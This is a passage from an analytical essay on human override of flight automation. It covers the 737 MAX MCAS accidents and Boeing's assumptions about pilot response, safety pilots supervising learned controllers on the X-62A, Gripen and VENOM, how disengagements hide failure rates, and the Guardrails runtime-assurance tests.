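The engines stayed near take-off power for most of the flight. The faulty sensor had also prevented the automatic throttle from receiving valid commands, and the crew received no explicit alert about this. An overspeed warning sounded from 05:41:21, while the stick shaker was still warning the captain that he was close to a stall.

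The crew went against the directive by restoring electric trim, but their decision was understandable. They had been pulling on the control column for minutes, the hand wheel wasn't working, and the thumb switches needed the electric motor. A long nose-up trim input might have relieved the force on the column, but they made only two very short ones. These reset MCAS, which activated again five seconds later. All 157 people aboard died.

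The fallback assumption failed more clearly here than the other five. The Lion Air crew on the flight to Jakarta used the same switches and could then trim by hand. They had been countering MCAS with electric trim, so the aircraft was probably closer to being in trim when they began trimming by hand. Whether the switches helped depended on when the crew used them, how far out of trim the aircraft was and how fast it was flying.

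The investigators disagree about how much weight to give the pilots' actions. The Ethiopian report's probable cause, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, begins with the repeated MCAS commands and the false sensor reading. The NTSB (2022) thought the investigation had given too little attention to human performance, and published its comments on the draft after the Ethiopian bureau left them out of its final report. The NTSB (2023) later disputed several of the findings.

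The crew might have survived if they had reduced power or trimmed further before using the cutout switches. It is fair to criticise the training, and perhaps the crew, for this. But an override is a weak safeguard for an airliner if it works only when pilots do several things in the right order, within seconds and during a stall warning.

### The response Boeing assumed

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate by mistake. The NTSB lists four assumptions about how pilots would respond:

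- they would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls;
- this would take no exceptional skill or strength;
- they would immediately trim away any extra force on the column;
- they would follow the procedures they had memorised.

These assumptions were standard in the industry, and FAA guidance allowed them. The NTSB refers to an "immediate" response without giving a time, but KNKT reports that Boeing used three seconds.

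The captain of Lion Air 610 pulled back on the column less than two seconds after the first MCAS activation began. But he was reacting to the nose going down, and pulling did not stop MCAS. At the second activation he took eight seconds to use the thumb switches. MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser could travel 0.8 degrees in three seconds and nearly 2.2 degrees in eight.

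Recognising the fault took much longer. The previous crew took three minutes and 40 seconds to use the cutout switches, and the crew of Lion Air 610 never used them. A tester who timed only the first pull on the column would have concluded that these pilots met the three-second assumption.

Boeing tested its assumptions in a flight simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor, so there was no stick shaker and no IAS DISAGREE or ALT DISAGREE alert. The simulator pilots faced one problem with fairly clear symptoms, whereas the accident crews had to identify it among several others.

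The simulator tests of this failure were also too mild. According to KNKT, they only went up to 0.6 degrees of movement. That was Boeing's original limit for MCAS, which it later raised to 2.5 degrees at low speed. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would trim out each movement.

These assumptions affected the aircraft's design. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a category that allows about one failure in 100,000 flight hours. The next category up, "hazardous", allows about one in ten million flight hours and generally requires two sensors. It would also have required a more detailed analysis, which could have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor.

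Boeing's argument was nearly circular. It justified using a single sensor on the grounds that pilots would handle a sensor failure, but the test of whether they could do so left that failure out. Boeing in effect assumed that *c* in the earlier calculation, the share of harmful activations that the operator stops in time, was close to 1. On the three flights that the NTSB examined, one crew regained control and landed. Three flights are far too few to estimate *c*, but they show that nobody should have taken a high value for granted.

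The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. Its then chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the assumptions and what the crews experienced. The NTSB stressed, however, that it had not analysed the accident pilots' actions in its recommendations.

It made seven recommendations to the FAA. The first was to require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX with every alert that could accompany a failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. The second was to apply the same requirement to all other transport aircraft with US type certificates, and the third was to notify foreign regulators.

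The other four dealt with future aircraft. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and then to require manufacturers to use them. It also asked the FAA to develop standards for systems that help crews find the most urgent problem among many alerts, and then to require that those systems be installed. The problem is wider than MCAS, since the NTSB also pointed to the 2009 crash of Air France 447, an Airbus whose crew also could not connect a series of failure messages to the right procedure.

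### The KC-46's version

The KC-46 is a military tanker based on the Boeing 767. Unlike the 737 MAX, it has MCAS because its weight and balance shift as it moves fuel between tanks and passes it to other aircraft. In March 2019 the Air Force told Air Force Magazine that the system compared readings from two sensors and disengaged if the pilot made a stick input. Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of procurement, likewise said in *Before 737 MAX, Boeing's Flight-Control System Included Key Safeguards* that the tanker had better sensor data and that a pilot who grabbed the stick was "completely in control".

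If that description is right, the KC-46 avoids the worst problem on the 737 MAX, because a pilot who feels the nose drop will pull back, and pulling back stops MCAS. The pilot doesn't have to know that MCAS exists or work out that it has failed.

However, a pilot could also cancel MCAS by mistake when the aircraft really is close to a stall. The Air Force did not specify how large an input had to be to cancel it, or whether MCAS could re-engage afterwards. F-16 testers rejected a similar rule for ground avoidance because a slight stick movement could ruin a recovery. They relied on a separate paddle switch to interrupt a recovery instead. The easier override is probably still the better choice for the tanker, because a fraction of a second matters less when MCAS takes several seconds to move the stabiliser, usually well above the ground.

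Two sensors are better than one, but if they disagree, a computer cannot tell from them alone which one is right. The Air Force did not explain what the KC-46 does in that case. Aviation Week's *Boeing's 767 Tankers Also Use Augmented Pitch System* (2019) reports that Boeing declined to say which kinds of sensor the tanker used.

After the second crash, the Air Force reviewed emergency procedures, simulator training and past mishaps involving autopilots across the whole service. It said it would act on anything relevant in Boeing's review of the 737 MAX. It saw no cause for concern about the KC-46, partly because no unexpected activation had occurred in testing.

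That last point is weak evidence. KNKT put the failure rate of the 737 MAX's sensors at roughly one per million hours, based on a single failure, so one would probably never occur by chance in a test programme lasting thousands of hours. Testers would have to deliberately feed a false reading into the system and reproduce all the alerts it would cause. The Air Force didn't mention such a test in its public answers, although it or Boeing may have done one. Boeing had also delivered the first KC-46 only two months earlier, so there was little operational experience with the aircraft.

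### Changes to the 737 MAX

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. It required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew carry out a procedure. Boeing changed the software first, because better instructions alone could not have met that requirement.

| | Original 737 MAX | Revised 737 MAX | KC-46, as described in 2019 |
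|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | One sensor | Two; MCAS does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | Two, compared |
| Repeated activation | Yes, five seconds after the pilot stops trimming | Once per high-angle event | Not stated |
| Pulling back on the column | Does not stop MCAS | Always leaves enough elevator to control the aircraft | Disengages MCAS |

The sensors on the two accident aircraft differed by about 21 and 59 degrees, so the new comparison would have kept MCAS inactive on both. It would not catch a fault that made both sensors wrong by a similar amount. In that case MCAS could still activate, but only once, and it would have to stop while the pilots could still control the aircraft with the column. Boeing also says that, under the new limit, pilots can override MCAS with the column.

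Another new monitor compares the two flight control computers and shuts down false trim commands. Boeing added it after a wider review found an extremely unlikely computer fault that would also have required pilots to respond quickly. Boeing also separated some of the trim wiring and made the AOA DISAGREE alert work on every aircraft.

Crews still have a role. Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures, and the FAA required new training that covered MCAS. Both tested the changes in simulators with airline pilots chosen to represent those who would fly the aircraft. The FAA also had Boeing test the aircraft near a stall with MCAS on and off, and found that the aircraft met the regulations either way. This supports the separability assumption, since the 737 MAX can be flown without MCAS and the sensor comparison can safely disable it.

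The hand wheel remains the fallback once the crew cut out electric trim. Boeing used a mock-up to measure how much force pilots could apply to the wheel, and flight tests to check its calculations of the force required. The FAA accepted the results up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed of 340 knots. Ethiopian Airlines 302 was already flying faster than that when the first officer tried the wheel, so these tests do not show that he could have turned it. The new limits on MCAS are meant to keep other crews from needing to turn the wheel in those conditions.

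## Safety pilots and learned flight controllers on the X-62A and other fighters

The US Air Force's X-62A, a research aircraft based on the two-seat F-16D, carries a safety pilot whose main job is to watch an experimental controller and take back control if it misbehaves. An airliner crew, by contrast, has to notice a failing function while flying, navigating and talking to air traffic control. Since December 2022, some of the X-62A's experimental controllers have been neural networks that learned air combat in simulation.

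Override should be most likely to work when the safety pilot is an attentive expert with little else to do. But published accounts disagree about whether safety pilots have shut off learned flight controllers, and when a pilot does, testers can't see what the controller would have done next.

### From simulation to flight

The X-62A, also called VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft), can imitate the handling of other aircraft, from a Cessna to a Boeing 747. The Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California uses it to train test pilots. Calspan, which supports the aircraft, reports that the X-62A's first flight with updated software for hosting AI was in September 2022.

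By then DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, had been running its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme for three years. ACE uses dogfighting, or close-range air combat, to study whether pilots can trust AI. The defence news site Warrior Maven reports that developers' programs flew simulated F-16s in a 2020 contest, and the winner beat an experienced human pilot 5–0. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme then skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft and went straight to the X-62A, which saved a year or more.

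The developers trained the controllers, called agents, by reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent uses information about the simulated aircraft and its surroundings to choose a command. The simulator calculates what happens next and returns a reward, a number that is higher for better results. The training algorithm then adjusts the neural network to make rewarding choices more likely. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, describe a common version in which a second network estimates how much reward to expect.

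An agent trained this way can discover manoeuvres that no pilot taught it, but its training doesn't teach it to avoid dangers that the simulator and the reward leave out. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the agents learned from "billions" of simulations and consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so the developers added structural limits before the agents flew a real aircraft. According to Warrior Maven, the early agents had not been trained to obey combat training rules either.

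An agent gives the aircraft much the same commands as a pilot does. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulated X-62A in which a learned controller commands the throttle, roll rate and g. The aircraft's other software then carries out those commands.

Agents from four developers flew the X-62A against simulated opponents in early December 2022. Hefron reported some differences from the simulations but no major problems. Engineers then changed the software almost daily. In one four-week test period, they refined up to 8 million neural network parameters per agent, according to The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024). In September 2023, the agents fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres and ending with nose-to-nose passes.

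### How the safety pilot takes over

The X-62A has three layers of protection around the agent. Its experimental control system works only within part of the F-16's range of speeds and manoeuvres, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. Within that range, software monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the agent, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot, as The Air Current explains. The aircraft then handles like an ordinary F-16. The safety pilot can also disengage the agent at any time.

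This arrangement satisfies several of the six assumptions unusually well. The F-16 flies well without the agent, so the separability assumption holds. The safety pilot takes over a familiar aircraft, and the safety trips date from the late 1990s, long before a neural network was installed. The disengagement mechanism is independent of the agent, so a fault in the network should not prevent disengagement.

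Colonel James Valpiani, then the Test Pilot School's commandant, told Prince in *The AI Test Force* that the X-62A can test immature software, which may perform badly, without putting the crew at real risk. He also said in 2024 that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems. The safety pilot and the trips allowed testers to fly agents that nobody could yet show to be safe. The safety of those flights is good evidence that the protections around the agents work, but much weaker evidence that the agents themselves are safe.

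The safety pilot's harder problems are having enough time to intervene and judging when to do so. In the 2023 dogfights the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, the gap was shrinking by 1,760 feet per second, which left just over a second before a possible collision. A safety pilot has to decide earlier than that, by predicting what the agent will do. This is difficult when a manoeuvre is unfamiliar, even if it is sound.

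Disengaging early also does little harm in a test. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a lost test run (an invented figure), the safety pilot should disengage whenever the chance of a collision exceeds one in 10,000. A pilot following that rule could shut off many agents that would not have hit anything.

### Conflicting accounts of disengagements

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* (April 2025), Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, said DARPA's dogfighting program ran into trouble soon after moving from simulation to a real aircraft. He said many of the new behaviours that had excited its developers were "reasons that the test pilots would shut off the autonomy" and end the test. He gave no dates or number of disengagements.

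Officials had given a different impression a year earlier:

| Speaker or source | Flights covered | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force announcement, April 2024 | Dogfights over Edwards | Test pilots did not have to use the safety switch |
| Hefron, April 2024 | Apparently the flights before the dogfights | Pilots never had to take control from the AI |
| DARPA video, April 2024 | "This test campaign" | No violations of the training rules |
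| Wallin, April 2025 | Early live flights, undated | Test pilots shut the AI off because of its new behaviours |

The Air Force announcement, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), is compatible with Wallin's account if he was describing earlier flights. His remark that the problem appeared "really quickly" fits that reading. But Hefron's statement seems to cover the earlier flights too. Two pilots were aboard on those flights, switching between agents to compare them, and Hefron said they never had to take control away from the AI. Placing Wallin's account in an earlier phase therefore doesn't fully resolve the conflict.

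The wording might explain why Hefron's and Wallin's accounts differ. A pilot who shuts off an agent because its manoeuvre looks strange has not necessarily "had to" do so. Hefron may have been counting only emergencies, while Wallin was counting every run that a pilot ended early. Alternatively, Wallin may have been retelling a story about simulator rehearsals or another DARPA test. The first explanation seems most likely because it requires neither man to be wrong, but only flight records with a reason for each disengagement could confirm it.

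The claim about training rules quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024) doesn't help to decide between them, because a flight also ends without a violation if a pilot or a safety trip disengages the agent just before it breaks a rule. None of these statements gives the number of safety trips.

*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, in The War Zone, describes another pilot rejecting an AI system. In DARPA tests "from several years ago" that put AI assistants in fighter cockpits, at least one pilot turned the assistant off before it could help, convinced that it would endanger him. The article does not name the programme, the aircraft or the date, so this could be one of the incidents behind Wallin's account and should not count as separate confirmation. The pilot may have prevented an accident or rejected useful help,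 but because he switched the assistant off, there was no way to find out which.

The summary of Wallin's CNAS report, *Safe and Effective* (2025), recommends that operators work with developers from the start, and warns that novel learned tactics can hinder adoption if developers ignore testers' and operators' concerns. Involving pilots early would catch manoeuvres that work only because a simulator lacks some real danger. But if developers simply train agents to avoid whatever alarms pilots, pilots will disengage them less often even if the agents are no safer. The agents might also lose good manoeuvres that are new to pilots.

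### Missile evasion and interception on the X-62A

In autumn 2025, students at the Test Pilot School flew a project called Have Remy, in which agents tried to evade simulated missiles. The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed "go". According to Aerospace America, they took back the controls after the agent dodged the missile, was hit by it or exceeded safety parameters.

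The agents sometimes flew in ways unfamiliar to the crew. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer, recalled that one agent tried to turn left by banking right and pushing the nose down relative to the cockpit, whereas a pilot would normally bank left and pull. The manoeuvre lifted the crew out of their seats before the aircraft went into a dive. Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said agents sometimes did things he would not recognise as a traditional way of evading a missile.

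Wang doesn't suggest that anyone interrupted this manoeuvre. The crews had already watched the agents perform their planned manoeuvres in a simulator, which probably made them less likely to mistake an odd manoeuvre for a failure. They had also agreed on reasons for ending a run, which makes the results easier to interpret, because a run stopped at a safety limit doesn't show whether it would have ended in a dodge or a simulated hit.

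OJ Sanchez, head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works research division, emphasised in Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) that the pilot "didn't have to do anything". Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points but not how many ended in each of the three ways. Some scenarios were impossible to survive, so even the number of hits would not be a simple measure of failure.

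The X-62A moved on to real targets in April 2026. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in a project called HAVE HEAT, an agent used an infrared sensor to track a T-38 jet and completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested software rules meant to keep an agent within limits set by its operators. Ryan gives no figures for disengagements in either project. Calculating a success rate for the intercepts would also require the number of attempts and the reasons any of them ended early. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes X-62A flights with automatic limits on a human pilot's commands.

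### The Gripen E and the VENOM F-16s

Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested a learned agent on a Gripen E, a fighter that was not built for research. The German company Helsing trained the agent, called Centaur, by reinforcement learning for combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fight with long-range missiles and sensors. On the third flight, Centaur faced a Gripen D flown by a human crew.

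Saab's press release, reprinted in Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), states that Centaur had control of the aircraft, manoeuvred it autonomously and cued the pilot to fire. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing's AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports that a safety pilot was aboard to take control if needed. The pilot could also override Centaur by not firing, because the cue was only advice.

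Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* reports instead that the first two flights took place in a simulator and that a pilot followed Centaur's commands on the third. If so, the pilot could have overridden the manoeuvres by ignoring the commands, and the third flight would have been a much weaker test of handing over control. Saab is probably the better source on its own aircraft, but the disagreement matters for anyone citing these flights as evidence about safety pilots.

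The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that Saab also switched off some of the outside command-and-control data to see how Centaur performed without it. The published accounts do not report whether the pilot took control during any of the runs, and three flights would be too few to estimate a takeover rate anyway.

The US Air Force is adapting ordinary F-16s under its VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model) programme. The aircraft began flying with the new equipment in June 2026, and an AI agent first controlled one in July. DARPA (2026) says the equipment works without changes to the F-16's core software and lets the pilot switch between human and AI control by flipping a switch. A pilot who takes over from the AI is therefore again flying an ordinary F-16.

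*VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026), published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes a test pilot flying alone. The early ACE flights on the X-62A had two pilots, so one could compare agents while the other watched the aircraft. A solo VENOM pilot has to watch both the agent and the test objectives, which is closer to what a pilot would face in service. Neither DARPA nor DVIDS gives disengagement figures.

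### How override hides failures

A safety pilot who disengages an agent protects the aircraft but ends the experiment. Testers then know that the pilot was worried, but they can't tell whether the agent would have failed.

Suppose an agent flies *n* runs. It fails in *f* of them, and in another *d* the pilot disengages it before the outcome is clear. If none of the disengaged runs would have ended in failure, the agent's failure rate without override is *f*/*n*. If all of them would have, it is (*f* + *d*)/*n*. The true rate for these runs lies somewhere between:

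*f*/*n* ≤ failure rate without override ≤ (*f* + *d*)/*n*.

If 100 runs include 2 failures and 10 disengagements, the failure rate without disengagement could be from 2%, if none of the disengaged runs would have failed, to 12%, if all of them would have.

Leaving out the ten disengaged runs gives 2 failures in 90, or 2.2%, which is probably too low. Safety pilots disengage agents when something looks wrong, so the disengaged runs were probably more dangerous than the others. Counting all ten as failures gives 12%, which is too high if the pilots were as cautious as they should be, because many of their disengagements would have been unnecessary.

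Flying more runs does not narrow this range. With 1,000 runs, 20 failures and 100 disengagements, it is still 2% to 12%. More runs reduce only the sampling uncertainty, which is separate. For the 100 runs, including sampling uncertainty at 95% confidence widens the range to roughly 0.2% to 20%.

Automatic safety trips hide outcomes in the same way. If the 100 runs also included five trips, the upper limit would rise to 17%. A report of no pilot disengagements, or of no broken rules, can therefore leave a large gap in the evidence if it omits the trips.

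The 2% figure is still useful for judging the safety of the test because it is the failure rate of the agent and the safety pilot together. The rest of the range matters for using the agent without that pilot. The Air Force expects ACE's lessons to inform its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which have nobody aboard to take the controls.

### What replay in simulation can recover

Engineers can replay a run in a simulator to try to find out what would have happened if the pilot had not disengaged the agent. They load the recorded positions, speeds and other conditions, start the same version of the agent just before the pilot stepped in, and let it continue.

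Suppose testers replay all ten disengaged runs in a simulator. Seven end safely, two end in failure, and the simulator can't reproduce the last one. The total is now either four or five failures, so the possible failure rate narrows from between 2% and 12% to between 4% and 5%.

That narrower range depends on the simulator's accuracy. If two of the seven apparently safe runs would have failed in the air, the true rate is 6% or 7%, which is outside the narrower range. The original range is not open to this error because it does not depend on any assumption about the missing outcomes.

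Lockheed Martin reports that its engineers could recreate the behaviour of the Have Remy agents in simulation, find faults and test corrections within hours. This suggests that replay can be practical, though the company does not quantify how closely the simulated and real flights matched. A simulator that reproduces ordinary manoeuvres well may still be wrong about the rare ones that make pilots disengage. Those manoeuvres may even be rare in training because the simulator gets them wrong. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said "it's all guesswork" until you fly (Copp, 2024, *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*).

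Engineers can check for this by starting the replay well before the disengagement. If the simulated aircraft doesn't follow the recorded path up to that moment, they have little reason to believe what it does afterwards and should leave the run in the unknown group. A good match makes the later part of the replay more credible but doesn't prove it accurate, because the aircraft may have been about to enter conditions that the simulator models badly.

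A dogfight adds another difficulty because the opponent reacts. The recording shows what the human pilot in the other F-16 did before the disengagement, but not what he would have done if the fight had continued. Engineers have to model his response, and a cautious model might avoid a collision that a real pilot would not.

A single safe replay may also be luck, because, as Valpiani warned, a machine-learning algorithm can respond to the same request in two different ways. Engineers should repeat each replay many times with small changes in the starting conditions and the opponent's actions. If an agent fails in 300 of 1,000 repetitions, engineers should count that run as about 0.3 of an expected failure rather than classify it as simply safe or unsafe.

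They also need the exact software that was flying. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that engineers could switch between two programmes' algorithms on the X-62A in minutes, and the ACE developers revised theirs almost every day. A hundred runs may therefore be 20 runs each by five different agents. Combining the results can hide one bad version among four good ones, and replaying a disengagement with a later version tests that version rather than the one that was flying.

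### Test pilots and line pilots

Even a complete record of disengagements would come mostly from test pilots. There is good reason to expect test pilots to catch a failing agent more often than line pilots, who fly in ordinary squadrons, but the published X-62A, Gripen and VENOM results do not compare the two groups.

A test pilot knows the agent is experimental and expects it to fail. The runs are short, and the pilot has usually studied the manoeuvre beforehand. Test conditions can also be favourable. For their proposed test of a learned controller on an X-62A or a Learjet, Hobbs and colleagues assume daylight, good visibility and no other traffic nearby. The safety pilot would take over if another aircraft came close.

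A line pilot would probably be doing something other than watching the AI. One aim of ACE was to let the pilot manage the wider battle while the AI handled the dogfight. Johan Segertoft, who runs Saab's Gripen business, said that an agent would free up the pilot's "brain power" for other things. If it does, the pilot is no longer watching it closely. After months without a failure, the pilot may not be expecting one. Hobbs and Li note that people generally assume at first that automation is perfect.

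If all ten disengagements in the example with 100 runs were necessary, the test pilots stopped ten of twelve failures, or 83 per cent. If line pilots stopped only half, six runs would end in failure instead of two, so the failure rate would triple with the same agent.

Line pilots might also disengage too often. They would know less about the agent than test pilots do and could easily mistake a strange but effective turn for a fault. That mistake wastes one run in a test, but in combat, shutting off an agent that is evading a missile could get the aircraft shot down. The caution that makes a good safety pilot could be harmful in combat, so a test pilot's disengagement rate doesn't set an upper or lower limit on a line pilot's.

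Flying skill matters most after control switches to the pilot. A test pilot has practised recovering aircraft from unusual positions, and a safety pilot such as Gray knows what to expect after a safety trip. A line pilot who has been looking at a map display may have to recover from an inverted dive without that experience. Training should reduce this part of the gap between test pilots and line pilots. Vigilance is harder to train because even an excellent pilot will eventually stop watching something that almost never goes wrong.

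ACE studied how far pilots trusted the AI while they did other work. The University of Iowa fitted L-29 jet trainers with sensors that measured pilots' physical responses as clues to their trust. But DARPA reports that Air Force test pilots flew these flights too. Measuring trust also doesn't show whether a pilot can catch a failure, since a pilot can distrust an agent and still notice its mistake too late.

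VENOM could provide more relevant evidence as it grows. Developmental test pilots have flown most of the early flights, but the programme also involves the 53rd Wing, which tests equipment for operational use. Boeing's wrong assumptions about how crews would respond to MCAS are a reason to include ordinary pilots in tests before relying on them to override an agent.

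## Guardrails on the X-62A: automation that limits what the pilot can command

On most X-62A test flights, a safety pilot supervises an experimental controller. On five flights in September 2024, a pilot instead flew the aircraft while software called Guardrails limited the pilot's commands, and the pilot tried to exceed those limits.

Auto GCAS takes over completely and then returns control to the pilot. Guardrails instead mixes its own commands with the pilot's, and its share of the command grows as the aircraft nears a limit. This makes it harder to say when the automation has intervened, or what a pilot would have to do to override it.

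### The parts of a runtime assurance system

Guardrails and Auto GCAS are both forms of runtime assurance. In their tutorial on the subject, Hobbs and colleagues divide such a system into four parts:

- a primary controller, which flies the mission;
- a monitor, which checks whether the aircraft is about to break a safety limit;
- a backup controller, which can keep the aircraft within the limit;
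- a decision rule, which determines whose command reaches the aircraft.

In Auto GCAS, the pilot is the primary controller and an automatic roll and pull-up is the backup, which takes over when the monitor's predicted path touches the safety buffer. Hobbs and Li treat a human pilot and a neural network as interchangeable in the role of primary controller. Engineers can't fully inspect the reasoning of either, so they add a monitor they do understand.

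Engineers then don't have to prove that the primary controller is safe, and they can replace it without checking the monitor again. This is useful on the X-62A, where developers have changed their agents almost daily. But runtime assurance adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for cyberattacks. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it when a simple controller could do the job, or when engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively.

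A monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can't brake in time. If the car can brake at 1 g, it needs about 330 feet to stop, so the monitor has to step in at least that far from the wall. The states from which the car can still stop are its safe set, which is smaller than the set of states in which it has not yet crashed.

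### How Guardrails changes a command

Singletary, Cohen, Molnar and Ames describe the method in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. They write each limit as a safety function *h*, which is positive inside the limit, zero at it and negative beyond it. For an altitude floor, *h* is the aircraft's height above the floor. For a geofence, a boundary the aircraft must not cross, they convert the aircraft's distance from the boundary into the time to reach it. If several limits apply, the software uses the smallest value of *h*.

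The method builds on the theory of control barrier functions, and *h* plays the same part as *b* in Altunkaya and Özkol's ground-avoidance design. The simplest rule restricts how quickly *h* may shrink:

*h*′ + *αh* ≥ 0,

where *h*′ is the rate of change of *h* and *α* is a positive setting. With an invented *α* of 0.2 per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above the floor may descend at up to 200 feet per second, but at 100 feet it may descend at only 20.

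Most designs of this kind solve an optimisation problem many times a second to find the permitted command closest to the pilot's. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* tested this in simulation with a neural network as the primary controller, on a model of the X-62A built from flight-test data. Because an aircraft can roll and pull only so hard, a permitted command may not exist. Engineers have to choose *h* so that one always does, which is difficult for an aircraft as complicated as a fighter.

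Guardrails avoids the optimisation by relying on a backup manoeuvre that engineers choose in advance. On the X-62A this was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, in whichever direction was shorter. The turn takes the aircraft away from a geofence, and the constant altitude keeps it between the floor and the ceiling. The software repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the backup turn began immediately.
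2. It finds the smallest value of *h* along that path and checks that the aircraft would complete the turn within a set time. Together these give a predicted margin, *h*ᵢ.
3. If *h*ᵢ is positive, the aircraft is in the safe set, because it can still turn away without crossing a limit.
4. It converts the margin into a blending factor, λ (lambda), which is close to 0 when the margin is large and reaches 1 when the margin is zero.
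5. It sends the aircraft a mixture of the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The blending factor is λ = e^(−*βh*ᵢ) while the margin is positive, and λ = 1 otherwise. With a larger *β*, the pilot keeps authority for longer and then loses it more suddenly.

In an example with invented figures, λ doubles with every 100 feet of margin lost. The pilot pushes the nose down towards the floor, commanding 0.5 g, while the backup commands a steady 1.5 g.

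| Predicted margin | λ | Pilot's share | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | 0.03 | 97% | 0.53 g |
| 200 ft | 0.25 | 75% | 0.75 g |
| 100 ft | 0.50 | 50% | 1.0 g |
| 0 ft | 1.00 | 0% | 1.5 g |

When the aircraft is descending, the predicted margin is smaller than its current height above the floor. For example, an aircraft 300 feet above the floor in a 5-degree dive at 400 knots would lose about 110 feet while pulling out at 1.5 g. Its margin is therefore about 190 feet, and λ is already about 0.27.

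Level flight takes 1 g, so a pilot who kept commanding 0.5 g would tend to level off about 100 feet above the floor. Pushing harder, to 0.2 g, would lower that height to about 70 feet. The pilot can therefore approach the floor but not go through it, because the pilot's share falls to zero as the margin runs out.

Guardrails handles g limits more simply. If the pilot asks for 7 g and the limit is 4 g, the software sends 4 g, with no blending.

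### Fourteen attempts to break the limits

The Test Pilot School flew the tests at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. They covered 14 scenarios, and Singletary and colleagues count all of them as successes. They describe six in detail:

| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard, asking for far more than 4 g | The command stayed within the limits; measured g went over by a fraction of a g |
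| Floor at 18,700 ft, ceiling at 22,700 ft | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | Neither was crossed; the aircraft bounced gently near the limits |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then rolled aggressively towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and stayed there, with λ close to 1 |
| Geofence and floor | Approached both at once, about 5 degrees nose-down | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up at 1 to 3 g |
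| Geofence, altitude and g | Flew at the fence, turned away, then attacked it again while descending | The aircraft banked to 75 degrees; at the floor the pilot pulled hard and got 4 g |
| Geofence, floor and g | Attacked the limits repeatedly for ten minutes | Fence and floor held; g went slightly over |

In the altitude test, λ stayed below 1, so the pilot always had some control. When the pilot steered away from the ceiling, λ fell quickly towards zero.

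The limits also affect one another. Lowering the g-limit to protect the pilot also reduces the airspace the pilot can use, because the aircraft needs more room to turn away from a fence. A level turn at 75 degrees of bank takes 3.9 g, almost the whole 4 g allowance. At an assumed 400 knots, an aircraft flying straight at a fence needs about 3,800 feet to turn away at that bank, or less than six seconds of flight. If a lower g-limit held it to 60 degrees, it would need about 8,200 feet and would have to start turning 12 seconds before reaching the fence.

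#### Where the model was wrong

The small g overshoots came from an error in the software's model of the aircraft, in which measured g rises smoothly to the commanded value and never passes it. The real aircraft's response is more complicated, and its measured g did pass the commanded value. Singletary and colleagues suggest commanding slightly less than the limit, or using a better model and limiting the measured g itself.

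The model also simplifies the X-62A to a single point with its nose always aligned with the flight path, and it leaves out wind. Guardrails did not control airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. Singletary and colleagues propose limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

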